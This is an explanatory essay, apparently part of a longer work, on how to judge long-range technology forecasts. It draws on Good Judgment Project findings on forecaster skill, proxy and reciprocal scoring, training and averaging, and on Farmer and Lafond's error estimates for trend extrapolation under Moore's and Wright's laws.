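Even a weak correlation greatly reduces the number of independent questions a list is worth. With ρ = 0.05, 384 questions are worth about 19 independent ones, and no list, however long, is worth more than 20. The engineer whose forecasts all depend on cheap hydrogen has a severe form of this problem. She would do better to spread her forecasts over unrelated technologies. If she asked ten questions about each of forty technologies, with a correlation of 0.5 within each technology and none between them, her 400 questions would be worth about 73 independent ones.

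A forecast of an unrepeatable event can be tested only once. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance that a fusion plant will supply a national grid by 2046, another gives 10%, and a reader considers them equally likely to be right. If it doesn't happen, the reader's confidence in the first forecaster should rise only from 50% to 52%. If it does happen, confidence in the second should rise to 91%. A surprising result can therefore be strong evidence against a forecast, but the more likely result provides almost no evidence. The reader has to judge the forecasters by their results on other questions and assume that their skill carries over.

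### How stable forecasting skill is

If some people have a lasting tendency to forecast well, those who do well on one set of questions should also do well on another. Atanasov and Himmelstein report a test of this with 515 members of the Good Judgment Project who worked alone and had made at least two forecasts on each of ten or more questions. Researchers randomly split each person's questions into two halves, averaging about 21 questions each. Scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.75, which is high for a measure of individual differences.

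Skill looked less stable from one season to the next. People's ranks on the project's leaderboard correlated at 0.37 between the second and third seasons and at 0.44 between the third and fourth. In the project's prediction markets, where participants traded on outcomes and were ranked by earnings, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.18.

In IARPA's second tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, teams tried to combine human judgement with statistical models. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting Forecaster Accuracy*, split each season's questions into those that resolved early and those that resolved late. The correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the two sets was 0.36 for 326 volunteers in the first season and 0.54 for 547 paid workers in the second.

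Part of the difference between these two seasons probably comes from how much people forecast. The volunteers chose how many questions to answer and averaged about 14. The paid workers had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session and answered about 55 questions each, so luck had less effect on their scores.

The 0.75 also comes from an easier test. Random halves of the questions cover the same months, so a person's free time and enthusiasm are much the same in both, and closely related questions can end up in different halves. Comparing early questions with late ones, or one season with the next, allows people and topics to change. The researchers also calculated accuracy in different ways, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the lower figures are still closer to what an outsider needs to know, which is how well a forecaster will do later.

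Adding questions solves only part of this problem. The Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates how a test's reliability changes with its length, implies that the correlation of 0.75 would fall to 0.41 with five questions in each half and rise to 0.93 with a hundred. But the correlation between seasons of the Good Judgment Project was below 0.45, even though seasons generally had more than a hundred questions. Many people answered only some of them.

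A correlation of 0.75 was possible with 21 questions in each half, even though telling 60% from 70% takes 384 questions, because the correlation describes a whole crowd, including people who are often badly wrong. Roughly sorting a mixed crowd is much easier than ranking two people who are nearly equally good.

Some of the stable difference between people also comes from diligence. Scores based on each person's last forecast on a question were more consistent between the two halves (0.83) than scores based on the first (0.68). Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that the last forecast partly reflects how much effort people habitually put into updating. Someone who must decide today whether to invest in hydrogen has only the engineer's first forecast for 2046, so 0.68 is the more relevant figure.

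### Choosing the superforecasters

Atanasov and Himmelstein advise organisers with enough time and money to recruit thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and select the top 2%. The Good Judgment Project chose its superforecasters similarly at the end of each season. *Crowd Prediction Systems*, which compares elite crowds with larger ordinary ones, warns that studies with fewer questions per season may identify the top performers less reliably.

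Anyone selected for a very high score has probably had some good luck and will tend to do less well next time, an effect called regression to the mean. If skill scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% are on average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.44 between seasons, the same people would average about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in the next season. That is still better than roughly 86% of their peers, so they would remain well worth listening to.

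This prediction is hard to check on the superforecasters because the project put them into elite teams, which may have made them more accurate and hidden some of the regression. Their later success is good evidence that combining selection with teamwork works, but weaker evidence about how much of each person's original score was due to skill.

### Past accuracy, intelligence and credentials

New forecasters don't have a record, so organisers have looked for other signs of skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein compared many of these signs on the same 515 people. The table shows how strongly each sign correlated with accuracy on a separate set of questions.

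| Sign of skill | Correlation with accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 0.74 |
| Forecasts close to the group's | 0.60 |
| Small changes when updating a forecast | 0.45 |
| Frequent updates | 0.32 |
| Intelligence tests | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge test | 0.10 |
| Open-mindedness questionnaire | 0.10 |
| Advanced degree | 0.01 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

Past accuracy is the best guide to forecasting skill, and people's descriptions of their own expertise don't help. Intelligence tests help a little. Their scores have a correlation of 0.27 with accuracy, which accounts for about 7% of the variation between forecasters.

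Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu also compared track records with tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge that forecasters took before the tournament. It took only twenty resolved questions for past performance, which included how actively people forecast, to predict accuracy on later questions better than the tests did. Among the volunteers, though, the number of forecasts someone had made predicted later accuracy better than their past accuracy did until about forty questions had resolved. A short record may therefore be more useful as evidence of effort than of accuracy.

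Credentials were also poor predictors of forecasting accuracy in medical research. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite a study in which physicians working on a clinical trial were no better than independent observers at predicting whether the treatment would work. In the same study, a researcher's h-index, a measure of how many influential papers she has published, did not correlate with accuracy. Another study found a small correlation of 0.15.

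These results show that a credential is not a substitute for a track record, but they don't show that technical knowledge is unimportant. An advanced degree can be in any subject, and most of the questions were about politics and economics. Atanasov and Himmelstein also note that a trait can look unimportant when everyone in the sample has a lot of it. For example, intelligence will predict little in a tournament that admits only people with an IQ above 140.

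Researchers have also tried to identify skilled forecasters faster with purpose-built tests. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a preprint, describes one that takes an hour, whereas a large tournament takes months. Researchers still have to validate any such test against questions that have already resolved.

### How a record can mislead

Leaving out failures is the simplest way to make a track record look better than it is, but a complete record can also mislead if people pay attention to it only because it is good. If 1,000 people guess the outcomes of ten even-odds events, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right. That person can publish a complete and accurate record, and journalists will want to interview her rather than the other 999. Readers need to know how many people made forecasts as well as how many each of them made.

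Forecasters can also choose easy questions or wait until the answer is almost clear. The Good Judgment Project dealt with this by scoring forecasts every day a question was open. Forecasters who skipped a question received their peers' median score on it, and those who joined late received the median for the days they had missed, so neither tactic gave an automatic advantage.

Nane and Cooke (2024) examined 6,761 expert forecasts with known answers and found that differences between questions accounted for more of the variation than differences between experts. Tournament organisers often adjust for difficulty by comparing each person with everyone else who answered the same question. If the average Brier score on a question is 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.10, someone who scores 0.10 is one standard deviation better than average. The same score would be poor on a question where the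 average is 0.02.

A more elaborate method, item response theory, comes from educational testing and gives more weight to questions that separate strong forecasters from weak ones. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu found that after 80 resolved questions, a model using this method explained 57% of the variation between volunteers on later questions, compared with 34% for a model using ordinary adjusted averages. The advantage was smaller in the second season, at 53% against 41% after 200 questions. Both methods need many people to answer the same questions, so they don't work for a futurist who is the only person to answer his own list of predictions.

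Similar problems affect language models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model can do well on a benchmark without being a good forecaster, because developers may have tuned it to the benchmark or because the questions aren't typical. The paper's gold standard is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and score the predictions once the outcomes are known, which for a twenty-year question can mean waiting twenty years.

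### Proxy scores

A proxy score is one that organisers can calculate before the outcome is known. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* gives the example of asking whether people will have travelled to Mars by 2030. Forecasters would have to wait years for payment and trust that the organisers would still be there to pay them. An intelligence agency that wants to hire good forecasters can't wait that long to identify them either.

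The usual method for scoring forecasters before outcomes are known starts by combining many people's forecasts on the same questions into a consensus. Each person's penalty on a question is the squared difference between her forecast and the consensus. If the consensus is 30% and she says 40%, her penalty is 0.01. If the consensus equaled the true chance of every event, this would rank people exactly as their expected Brier scores would.

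Proxy scores predict accuracy well on short-range questions. An early test with 30 questions compared forecasters in pairs, and the one with the better proxy score was also more accurate on a different set of questions about 65% of the time. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's comparison, proxy scores had a correlation of 0.60 with accuracy on other questions. The correlation was still 0.52 when the scores used only each person's first forecast, which organisers have almost as soon as a question opens.

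Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, asked 175 people to forecast 11 events five times each. They split the events into groups of five and six in all 462 possible ways, and used proxy scores on one group to predict accuracy on the other. The average correlation was 0.44. Proxy scores were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than strong ones, as expected, because someone's forecasts can be far from the crowd's through carelessness or through knowledge the others lack.

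When the consensus is wrong, forecasters who share its error get the best proxy scores. Suppose an event has a true chance of 10% and the consensus is 50%. A forecaster who correctly says 10% gets a penalty of 0.16, the same as someone who says 90%, while anyone who says 50% gets no penalty. Adding people or questions doesn't help if they share the same bias.

The good results also come largely from crowds that expected organisers to check their forecasts against real outcomes. Members of the Good Judgment Project competed on Brier scores, so they had a reason to aim for the truth, and their consensus was a good substitute for it. A crowd forecasting 2046 may be just as sincere, but outcomes won't have corrected it. Atanasov and Himmelstein still expect measures of this kind to be the most useful way to spot talent in an open tournament with very long-range questions. They were comparing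 the measures available, and had no long-range results to test that judgement on.

### Reciprocal scoring

Proxy scoring rates forecasts that people have already made, whereas in reciprocal scoring, organisers tell forecasters in advance that their score will depend on how well they predict other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version in which organisers divide people with strong track records into two separate teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and is scored on the squared distance between the prediction and that median. The organisers use the resulting forecasts as their answer.

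The hope is that people who can't communicate will all give the true answer because it is the most natural one to agree on. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a newsletter post about the proposal, calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, meaning one that people choose because they expect others to choose it.

Forecasters could also converge on other answers. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and who win a prize only if they agree. They could all answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Each answer is stable because anyone who changes hers alone loses the prize. But if the others know that one of the three always models carefully, and expect that anyone who does so will reach the same answer, only the careful answer remains stable.

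Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021. They asked for forecasts of ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, on a date less than four weeks away. They told one randomly chosen group that the five people closest to the outcomes would each win $100. They told another group that the prizes would go to the people closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and they told a control group that the winners would be drawn at random. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions and competed on accuracy.

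Paying people to match reality and paying them to match the superforecasters were about equally effective, with median error scores of −0.53 and −0.52, compared with −0.34 for the control group (in units of the control group's standard deviation; lower is better). On a second measure, which covered each person's full range of estimates and not only the central one, people paid to match reality did somewhat better than those paid to match the superforecasters (−0.61 against −0.51). The superforecasters beat all three groups on the main measure, with a median of −0.87.

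This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate people as well as scoring against real outcomes does. It isn't evidence that a person with a good reciprocal score is a skilled forecaster, because the study compared the accuracy of groups. The target was also unusually trustworthy, since the superforecasters were competing to predict real outcomes. On a question about 2046, each team would be predicting the forecasts of another team whose accuracy nobody can yet check.

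Karger and colleagues say the method could go wrong if, for example, forecasters are lazy or agree on answers with a friend on the other team. They suggest making forecasters explain their reasoning, keeping team membership anonymous and using more than two teams.

Private information is a harder problem. A forecaster who finds an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if she thinks the other team won't find it. Karger and colleagues reply that if each member of a team of fifty has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that nobody does. This is reassuring for published articles, but it doesn't help an engineer who has seen her own laboratory's unpublished results, since nobody on the other team could have seen them.

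A shared bias is the most serious danger because it can't be detected from the scores. A forecaster who thinks the others are too optimistic about hydrogen will score best by submitting an optimistic forecast too. If she shares their optimism, she won't notice the problem. Karger and colleagues assume in their mathematical model that each person's information is centred on the truth, so the model can't show what happens when everyone's information is off in the same direction. To make this unlikely, they recruit people with good track records, so the method still depends on outcomes from earlier, shorter-range questions.

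### Combining real results with proxies

Tournament organisers can combine outcomes with proxies. If half of the questions have resolved, they can use real accuracy on those and proxy scores on the rest. Atanasov and Himmelstein tested a combination of this kind with a statistical model that keeps a measure only if it clearly improves the prediction. The model kept both past accuracy and how close each person's first forecasts on the new questions were to the group's consensus at the time. It also gave positive weight to relatively confident first forecasts, and no weight to intelligence tests, education or self-rated expertise.

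*Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* (Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock, 2023) is also about finding good forecasters sooner. Faster scoring is most valuable when some outcomes arrive early. But if a group is wrong about hydrogen for 2046 and right about most things that resolve next year, the early results will make its members look reliable while they gain points in the proxy part of their scores for agreeing about hydrogen. It therefore helps to see the two parts of a combined score separately.

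### Early milestones

Another approach is to find nearer-term events that bear on the long-range question. Suppose the engineer gives hydrogen lorries a 40% chance of dominating European sales in 2046. She thinks the chance that Europe will have a large network of hydrogen filling stations by 2031 is 80% if the lorries go on to dominate and 40% if they don't. She should then give the network a 56% chance. Her forecast for 2046 should rise to 57% if the network exists in 2031 and fall to 18% if it doesn't.

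The 56% forecast will get a real Brier score in 2031, which is a major advantage over proxies. If the whole group expects the network and it never appears, they will find out fifteen years before 2046. But the score tests only the 2031 forecast, not her claim that the network is twice as likely if hydrogen wins. That claim determines how much the milestone should change her forecast for 2046.

Good milestones are hard to find. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes proxies for long-run outcomes as elusive, and suggests scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' views about which questions are informative. This has the same weakness as reciprocal scoring, because a group with a mistaken picture of how a technology develops may agree on the wrong milestones. The group can then forecast those milestones very well and still be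 wrong about the technology in 2046.

A milestone may also fail to separate forecasters who disagree. An optimist and a pessimist about hydrogen in 2046 may both expect few filling stations in 2031, the optimist because she thinks growth will come later, so both would get the same score. The most useful milestones are those to which rival forecasters give very different probabilities, so it helps to have the rivals choose them together.

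### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks what will happen if something else happens first, such as whether hydrogen lorries will dominate if the European Union bans new diesel lorries by 2035. Forecasters state a probability, and organisers score it only if the ban takes place. Such questions can show whether two people disagree about the technology or about the politics. But if each condition has a 10% chance of being met, a tournament needs about 3,840 conditional questions to get the 384 results needed to tell 60% from 70%.

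The difference between a forecaster's answers to a pair of conditional questions can be a misleading measure of a policy's effect. Karger and colleagues give the example of asking for the number of American COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. Governments are more likely to impose a mandate when the epidemic is severe, so a forecaster might predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if she is sure that mandates save lives. Similarly, a government might ban diesel because hydrogen is already displacing it, so a high forecast for hydrogen after a ban would be little evidence of the ban's effect.

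A conditional forecast can expose a mistake that the whole group shares, but only if the condition is met, because organisers otherwise discard the forecast. The problem is worst for conditions that almost never occur, since forecasters have little reason to think carefully about answers that organisers will almost never score.

Karger and colleagues try to avoid the causal problem by asking forecasters to imagine that a government introduces a policy immediately while everything else stays the same. Two teams of a dozen proven forecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate American COVID-19 deaths under eleven policies and two combinations of policies. The teams' estimates converged, and Karger and colleagues judge that the teams' recommendations stand up well in hindsight. But nobody can observe how many people would have died under the policies the government didn't adopt, so both teams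 could have made the same mistake.

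## What method adds on its own

A reader who can't wait to see whether a long-range forecast comes true might judge it by the procedure that produced it. This makes sense only if some procedures work better than others when similar people use them. The Good Judgment Project tested this by randomly assigning people to different procedures.

### Training and teamwork

In the project's first year, Mellers and colleagues divided 1,593 people into nine groups that differed in training and in how people worked. Some had no training, and others took a 45-minute course in either building scenarios (imagining a wider range of futures and using decision trees) or probability (starting from how often similar events happen, averaging several estimates and guarding against overconfidence). Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of others' forecasts, and some worked in teams of up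 to 25 that shared news and criticised each other's reasoning online. In the second year, the researchers kept the probability course and the teams. They scored forecasts on 199 questions over the two years.

Training and teamwork each improved accuracy in both years. Seeing other people's forecasts also helped, but less than being able to discuss them. The table shows average Brier scores, halved to fit the 0-to-1 scale, for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

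| Group | Year 1, first week | Year 1, last week | Year 2, first week | Year 2, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.22 | 0.155 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Alone, probability course | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Team, untrained | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Team, probability course | 0.175 | 0.095 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

A shorter horizon improved forecasts more than training and teamwork did. In both years, untrained people working alone did better in the last week of a question than trained teams did in the first. The first week is the closest this experiment comes to long-range forecasting, and the evidence for training is weaker there. In the second year, trained teams did slightly worse than untrained teams in the first week, and the benefit of training was statistically clear only in the middle of the period a question was open. However, some people in the second year's untrained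 groups had taken the scenario course the year before, so the comparison probably understates the benefit of training.

The project repeated the training experiment for four years, with courses of an hour or less. Among people working alone, those trained in probability had Brier scores 10% better than the untrained group in the first year, and later versions of the course improved scores by 12%, 6% and 7%. The gains were between 0.01 and 0.025 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is a lot for an hour's training but not enough to turn a poor forecaster into an excellent one.

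A year of practice and scores added little. In the second year, untrained veterans of the tournament and untrained newcomers both averaged 0.195, while trained veterans averaged 0.17 and trained newcomers 0.175. In the third year, untrained veterans did slightly worse than untrained newcomers. Forecasters chose whether to return, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison between randomly assigned groups, but it suggests that a short course in method can improve forecasts more than a year of seeing one's own results.

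People who frequently updated their forecasts did better. Trained forecasters tended to make more forecasts on each question, but this explained only a small part of the benefit of training in the first and third years and no detectable part in the second and fourth. Training and teamwork still helped after Mellers and colleagues accounted for how early people forecast and how often they updated.

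In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which lessons they had used. They did best when they said they had started from the base rate of similar events. Lessons about politics, such as studying the main players and their preferences, had no clear link with accuracy. These are only correlations, and they can mislead. For example, forecasters who reported doing a post-mortem had the worst scores, probably because people do post-mortems after bad forecasts. Still, the base-rate result is encouraging for long-range forecasting, because anyone can look up a base rate without feedback on their own forecasts.

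Forecasters who follow a good procedure can still be surprised. One question in the first year asked whether there would be a deadly confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered it as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, worse than the 0.655 of untrained people working alone. Their procedure was still better, but this only became clear over many questions.

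### Bias, information and noise

Training could improve forecasts by correcting a systematic error, helping people find more useful evidence, or making their answers less erratic. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues built a statistical model to separate these effects in *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021). They explain it with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. The expected Brier scores below follow from their example.

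| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | 25% | 0.1875 |
| Knows the result of the first toss (information) | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Wrongly thinks heads has a 60% chance (bias) | 36% | 0.1996 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first toss (noise) | 0% or 50% | 0.25 |

The forecaster who follows the unrelated toss is right on average, since her forecasts average 25%. But they move up and down for reasons that have nothing to do with the outcome, so she would do better to ignore the toss. In real life, she might be someone who changes her forecast after every news story.

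Satopää and colleagues applied the model to Good Judgment Project questions that stayed open for at most 180 days, using the forecasts people held 30 days before each question resolved. They compared each pair of groups on the same set of 87 to 191 questions. Bias, information and noise affect each other, so the share of an improvement credited to each depends on the order in which they change in the calculation. The researchers therefore averaged the results over all six possible orders.

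In one model-based analysis, training, teamwork and putting superforecasters together all worked mainly by reducing noise. This is odd for training, which was meant to correct biases. Forecasters tended to overestimate the chance that things would change. In the comparison between trained and untrained people working alone, change happened about 19% of the time, and the untrained group's bias alone was enough to raise an average forecast to about 33%. Training reduced this bias only from 0.46 to 0.45 on the model's scale. Superforecasters had almost none (−0.09, against 0.22 for ordinary trained teams), but the project had selected them for accuracy, so their procedure can't explain the whole difference.

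According to *Forecasting Accuracy*, an Entropic Thoughts blog post about the paper, training reduced noise a little and teamwork reduced it a lot. The post also says that teams gathered more information when the outcome was near and had less bias when it was further away. However, the analysis only covered forecasts made up to 60 days before the outcome.

These results are only moderately encouraging for long-range forecasting. An engineer can make her twenty-year forecasts less erratic by using the same base rates and steps every time, without waiting to see how the forecasts turn out. But a bias about how quickly technology changes could cause much larger errors over twenty years than over thirty days, and a short course seems to do little to reduce bias.

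### Averaging forecasts

Averaging several people's forecasts is the simplest way to reduce noise. Suppose three forecasters give an event 20%, 40% and 90%, and it happens. Their penalties are 0.64, 0.36 and 0.01, an average of 0.337. The average of their forecasts is 50%, which gets a penalty of only 0.25. The gap is no accident, because for any group and any outcome:

members' average penalty = penalty of the average forecast + variance of the members' forecasts

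An average of several forecasts is therefore never less accurate than those forecasts are on average, and its advantage grows the more they disagree. It can still be less accurate than the best forecaster, who in this case said 90%, but people usually don't know in advance who that will be.

Averaging helps much less when people make the same mistakes, for the same reason that related questions add little to a track record. Suppose each forecaster is typically off by 20 percentage points. With ten forecasters whose errors are independent, the average is typically off by 6.3 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is typically off by 14.8 points, and even a thousand forecasters would only reduce that to about 14.1. Averaging also doesn't reduce a bias that everyone shares. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021), Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found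 that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more elaborate statistical methods also reduce bias and make better use of information.

Averaging can also waste information. In the coin game, suppose one person sees that the first toss was heads and another sees that the second was heads. Each gives two heads a 50% chance, so the average is 50%, although together they know it happened. The Good Judgment Project's best formula therefore moved the group's forecast closer to 0% or 100%. It also gave some forecasters more weight than others and gave older forecasts less weight. Organisers can learn from resolved questions how far to move the forecast and which forecasters to give more weight, but they have no resolved questions to guide them when a group forecasts 2046.

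Who is in the crowd can matter more than how organisers combine its forecasts. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, small crowds of superforecasters beat ordinary crowds about three times their size. That advantage was much larger than the difference between prediction markets and team polls, which were statistically tied. Procedures for combining forecasts are useful, but organisers still need to identify skilled forecasters.

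### Moore's law and Wright's law

A forecaster can also rely entirely on a formula. Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. People now use "Moore's law" more broadly for the rule that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. To apply this rule, a forecaster measures how fast the cost has been falling and assumes that it will keep falling at the same rate.

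The rule is informative because the percentage differs enormously between technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015) report in *How predictable is technological progress?* that a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Since 1980, the cost of solar modules has fallen by about 10% a year. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, while the cost of nuclear power has roughly doubled or tripled.

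Wright's law, which dates from 1936, links cost to experience instead of time. It holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles:

cost = A × (cumulative production)^(−b)

If b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%. A forecaster who uses this rule also has to forecast production.

Farmer and Lafond report that Béla Nagy and colleagues tested these rules and several alternatives in 2013, on a set of technologies very close to their own. Moore's and Wright's laws performed best, in a rough tie. The two laws give similar forecasts when production grows exponentially, as it roughly did for most of these technologies. For example, if cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, then costs fall by about 7% a year, the kind of steady decline Moore's law describes.

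The two rules give different forecasts when production growth speeds up or slows down. If European governments ordered so many hydrogen lorries that cumulative production doubled every year, Wright's law would predict a 20% fall in cost each year, while Moore's law would still predict 7%. A government therefore can't use the tie between the rules to judge whether buying more lorries would make them cheaper. Falling costs might have caused the past growth in production.

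### How far off a trend forecast should be

A trend line by itself gives a single number, and a reader needs to know how far off it is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond worked this out for Moore's law by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. In logarithms, a change of 0.1 is roughly 10% and a change of 0.69 is a factor of two. Let y be log cost, μ the average yearly change, and n the random shock in a particular year:

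y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

In the random walk model, shocks are permanent. If a silicon shortage makes solar modules 20% more expensive than expected, the next forecast starts from the higher price. The older approach, fitting a straight line through all the data, assumes that the price will return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

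Suppose the shocks are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of σ, which measures how volatile the technology's cost is. After τ more years, log cost will be:

y(t + τ) = y(t) + τμ + the sum of τ future shocks

The forecaster doesn't know μ, so she uses the average of the last m yearly changes, which takes m + 1 years of data. If this estimate is μ̂, her forecast is y(t) + τμ̂ and her error is:

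error = τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of τ future shocks

The future shocks contribute a variance of τσ². The estimate μ̂ is an average of m changes that each have a variance of σ², so its own variance is σ²/m. She multiplies her mistake about the trend by τ years, which multiplies its variance by τ² and gives σ²τ²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

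Future shocks and mistakes about the trend contribute equally to a forecaster's expected error when the forecast horizon is as long as the record of past changes. At longer horizons, most of the expected error comes from misjudging the trend.

This formula is too optimistic, and Farmer and Lafond make two corrections. The forecaster has to estimate the volatility from the same short record, so they multiply the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3) and replace the bell curve with Student's t distribution, which allows for more large errors. Surprises also tend to carry over from one year to the next. In their preferred model, each year's change contains that year's surprise plus a fraction θ = 0.63 of the previous year's. The variance, before the correction for estimated volatility, becomes approximately:

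σ² × [(1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

The table shows one standard deviation of error for a technology with a volatility of σ = 0.1 a year and m = 15.

| Horizon | Simple formula, log cost | As a factor | With both corrections, log cost | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.10 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 1.12 |
| 5 years | 0.26 | 1.29 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| 10 years | 0.41 | 1.50 | 0.59 | 1.80 |
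| 20 years | 0.68 | 1.98 | 1.00 | 2.71 |

At twenty years, the simple formula gives an error of about a factor of two in either direction, and the corrections raise this to 2.7. A forecast this vague can still be useful. If log cost has been falling by 0.1 a year, the rule's central forecast for twenty years from now is about 14% of today's price. Even at 2.7 times that price, the technology would cost about 37% of what it does today.

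The method also gives probabilities that someone can score. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in the price of solar modules to forecast prices up to 2030. The log price had a trend of −0.10 a year and a volatility of 0.15. Their central forecast for the log price in 2030 was 1.7 below the 2013 level, with a standard deviation of about 1.03, which left a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. They also compared solar with a hypothetical technology that cost a third as much in 2013 and wasn't getting cheaper on average. After about 11 years, solar was more likely than not to be cheaper.

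### Testing a rule on the past

Farmer and Lafond checked their error formula with a backtest, which applies a rule to old data as if the later data were unknown. They collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each technology, they started from every possible year, estimated the trend and volatility from the latest six years of data available at that point, and forecast the cost in every later year up to twenty years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts that they could compare with the actual costs.

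To combine results for things as different as transistors and milk, they divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility. The scaled errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicted. Without a carry-over of surprises from year to year, the formula underestimated the average squared error by about a factor of two. With carry-over included (θ = 0.63), it fitted well across almost the whole range of horizons. Using more past data also made forecasts more accurate by about the expected amount, which suggests that the trends were fairly stable.

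The forecasts were slightly optimistic at long horizons, where costs fell a little more slowly than predicted. Farmer and Lafond found no clear sign of this bias up to 11 years ahead, but some evidence of it beyond that.

The 6,391 forecasts cover overlapping periods, so they provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent forecasts. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by comparing their results with those from simulated data that had the same overlaps. But there is little evidence at the longest horizons. Going by the lengths of the records, only nine of the 53 technologies have enough data for even one twenty-year forecast. Together they provide 121 such forecasts, 54 of which are for the cost of American milk. Farmer and Lafond report that giving every technology equal weight made no important difference to their overall results, but equal weighting still leaves only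 nine technologies at twenty years.

The choice of technologies also made the test easier. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether its cost had clearly fallen, which a forecaster in the past couldn't have done. They removed 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the 1960s might well have expected nuclear power to become cheaper and included it. The results are good evidence about technologies known to keep improving, but weaker evidence about a new technology that might not improve.

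Even so, anyone can find out today how a fixed rule would have done in 1970, because it gives the same answer whoever applies it and that answer doesn't depend on knowing what happened later. An engineer can't make an honest forecast from 1970, because she already knows how things turned out. If she starts a twenty-year record now, she will have to wait until 2046 for the results. Outsiders can also test the rule themselves, so they don't need to trust the person using it.

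This works only if the backtested technologies resemble the one he cares about. Farmer and Lafond assume that the technologies all follow the same kind of random process, differing only in trend and volatility, and they call this assumption bold. Their results support it for the technologies they tested, but 39 of the 53 were chemicals or metals, so the assumption is safer for a new plastic than for a new kind of lorry.

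### Rules and experts

Farmer and Lafond think expert opinion is valuable but worry that experts share the same information, copy each other or have a stake in the answer. Their clearest example is nuclear power in the United States, where cost forecasts were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, and averaging them would not have corrected the shared error.

Their comparisons for solar power are more mixed. In one survey, individual experts gave narrower ranges for future solar costs than the random-walk model did, which may mean they were overconfident. But the experts forecast the cost of electricity and the model forecast the cost of modules, so the ranges needn't match. Experts in another survey gave estimates similar to the model's for the chance that modules would cost less than $0.30 a watt in 2030.

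These examples are few and were chosen by the people who developed the rule, so they don't show that rules are generally more accurate than experts. But they are a reason to ask any expert how and why her forecast differs from the trend. If she expects hydrogen fuel cells to become cheaper much faster than they have so far, she should be able to point to something the past data doesn't reflect. Farmer and Lafond recommend using both methods side by side.

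### Where extrapolation fails

Extrapolation needs a long record, and the technologies people most want to forecast are often too new to have one. With σ = 0.1 and only five past changes, one standard deviation at twenty years is a factor of 2.7 under the simple formula, and about 4 after allowing for the error in estimating volatility from so few changes. With three past changes, the corrected standard deviation is not finite. Fusion plants have no price history because none has sold electricity, so a forecaster has to choose comparable technologies, which brings back personal judgement.

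The thing being measured must also stay the same. Unlike a television, a kilowatt-hour of electricity is much the same product as it was fifty years ago. If quality improves while the price stays flat, a record of prices will miss most of the progress. Safety and pollution rules can even raise the cost of a power station while making it better.

Trends can also change direction. The cost of building coal plants in the United States fell for decades, then began to rise around 1980. Farmer and Lafond kept such breaks in their data, so their error estimates allow for breaks of the usual size and frequency, but not for an upheaval that the data doesn't include. Much of their data on chemicals comes from a book published in 1972, a year before the first oil crisis, so those records can't show how accurate the rule would have been during that crisis.

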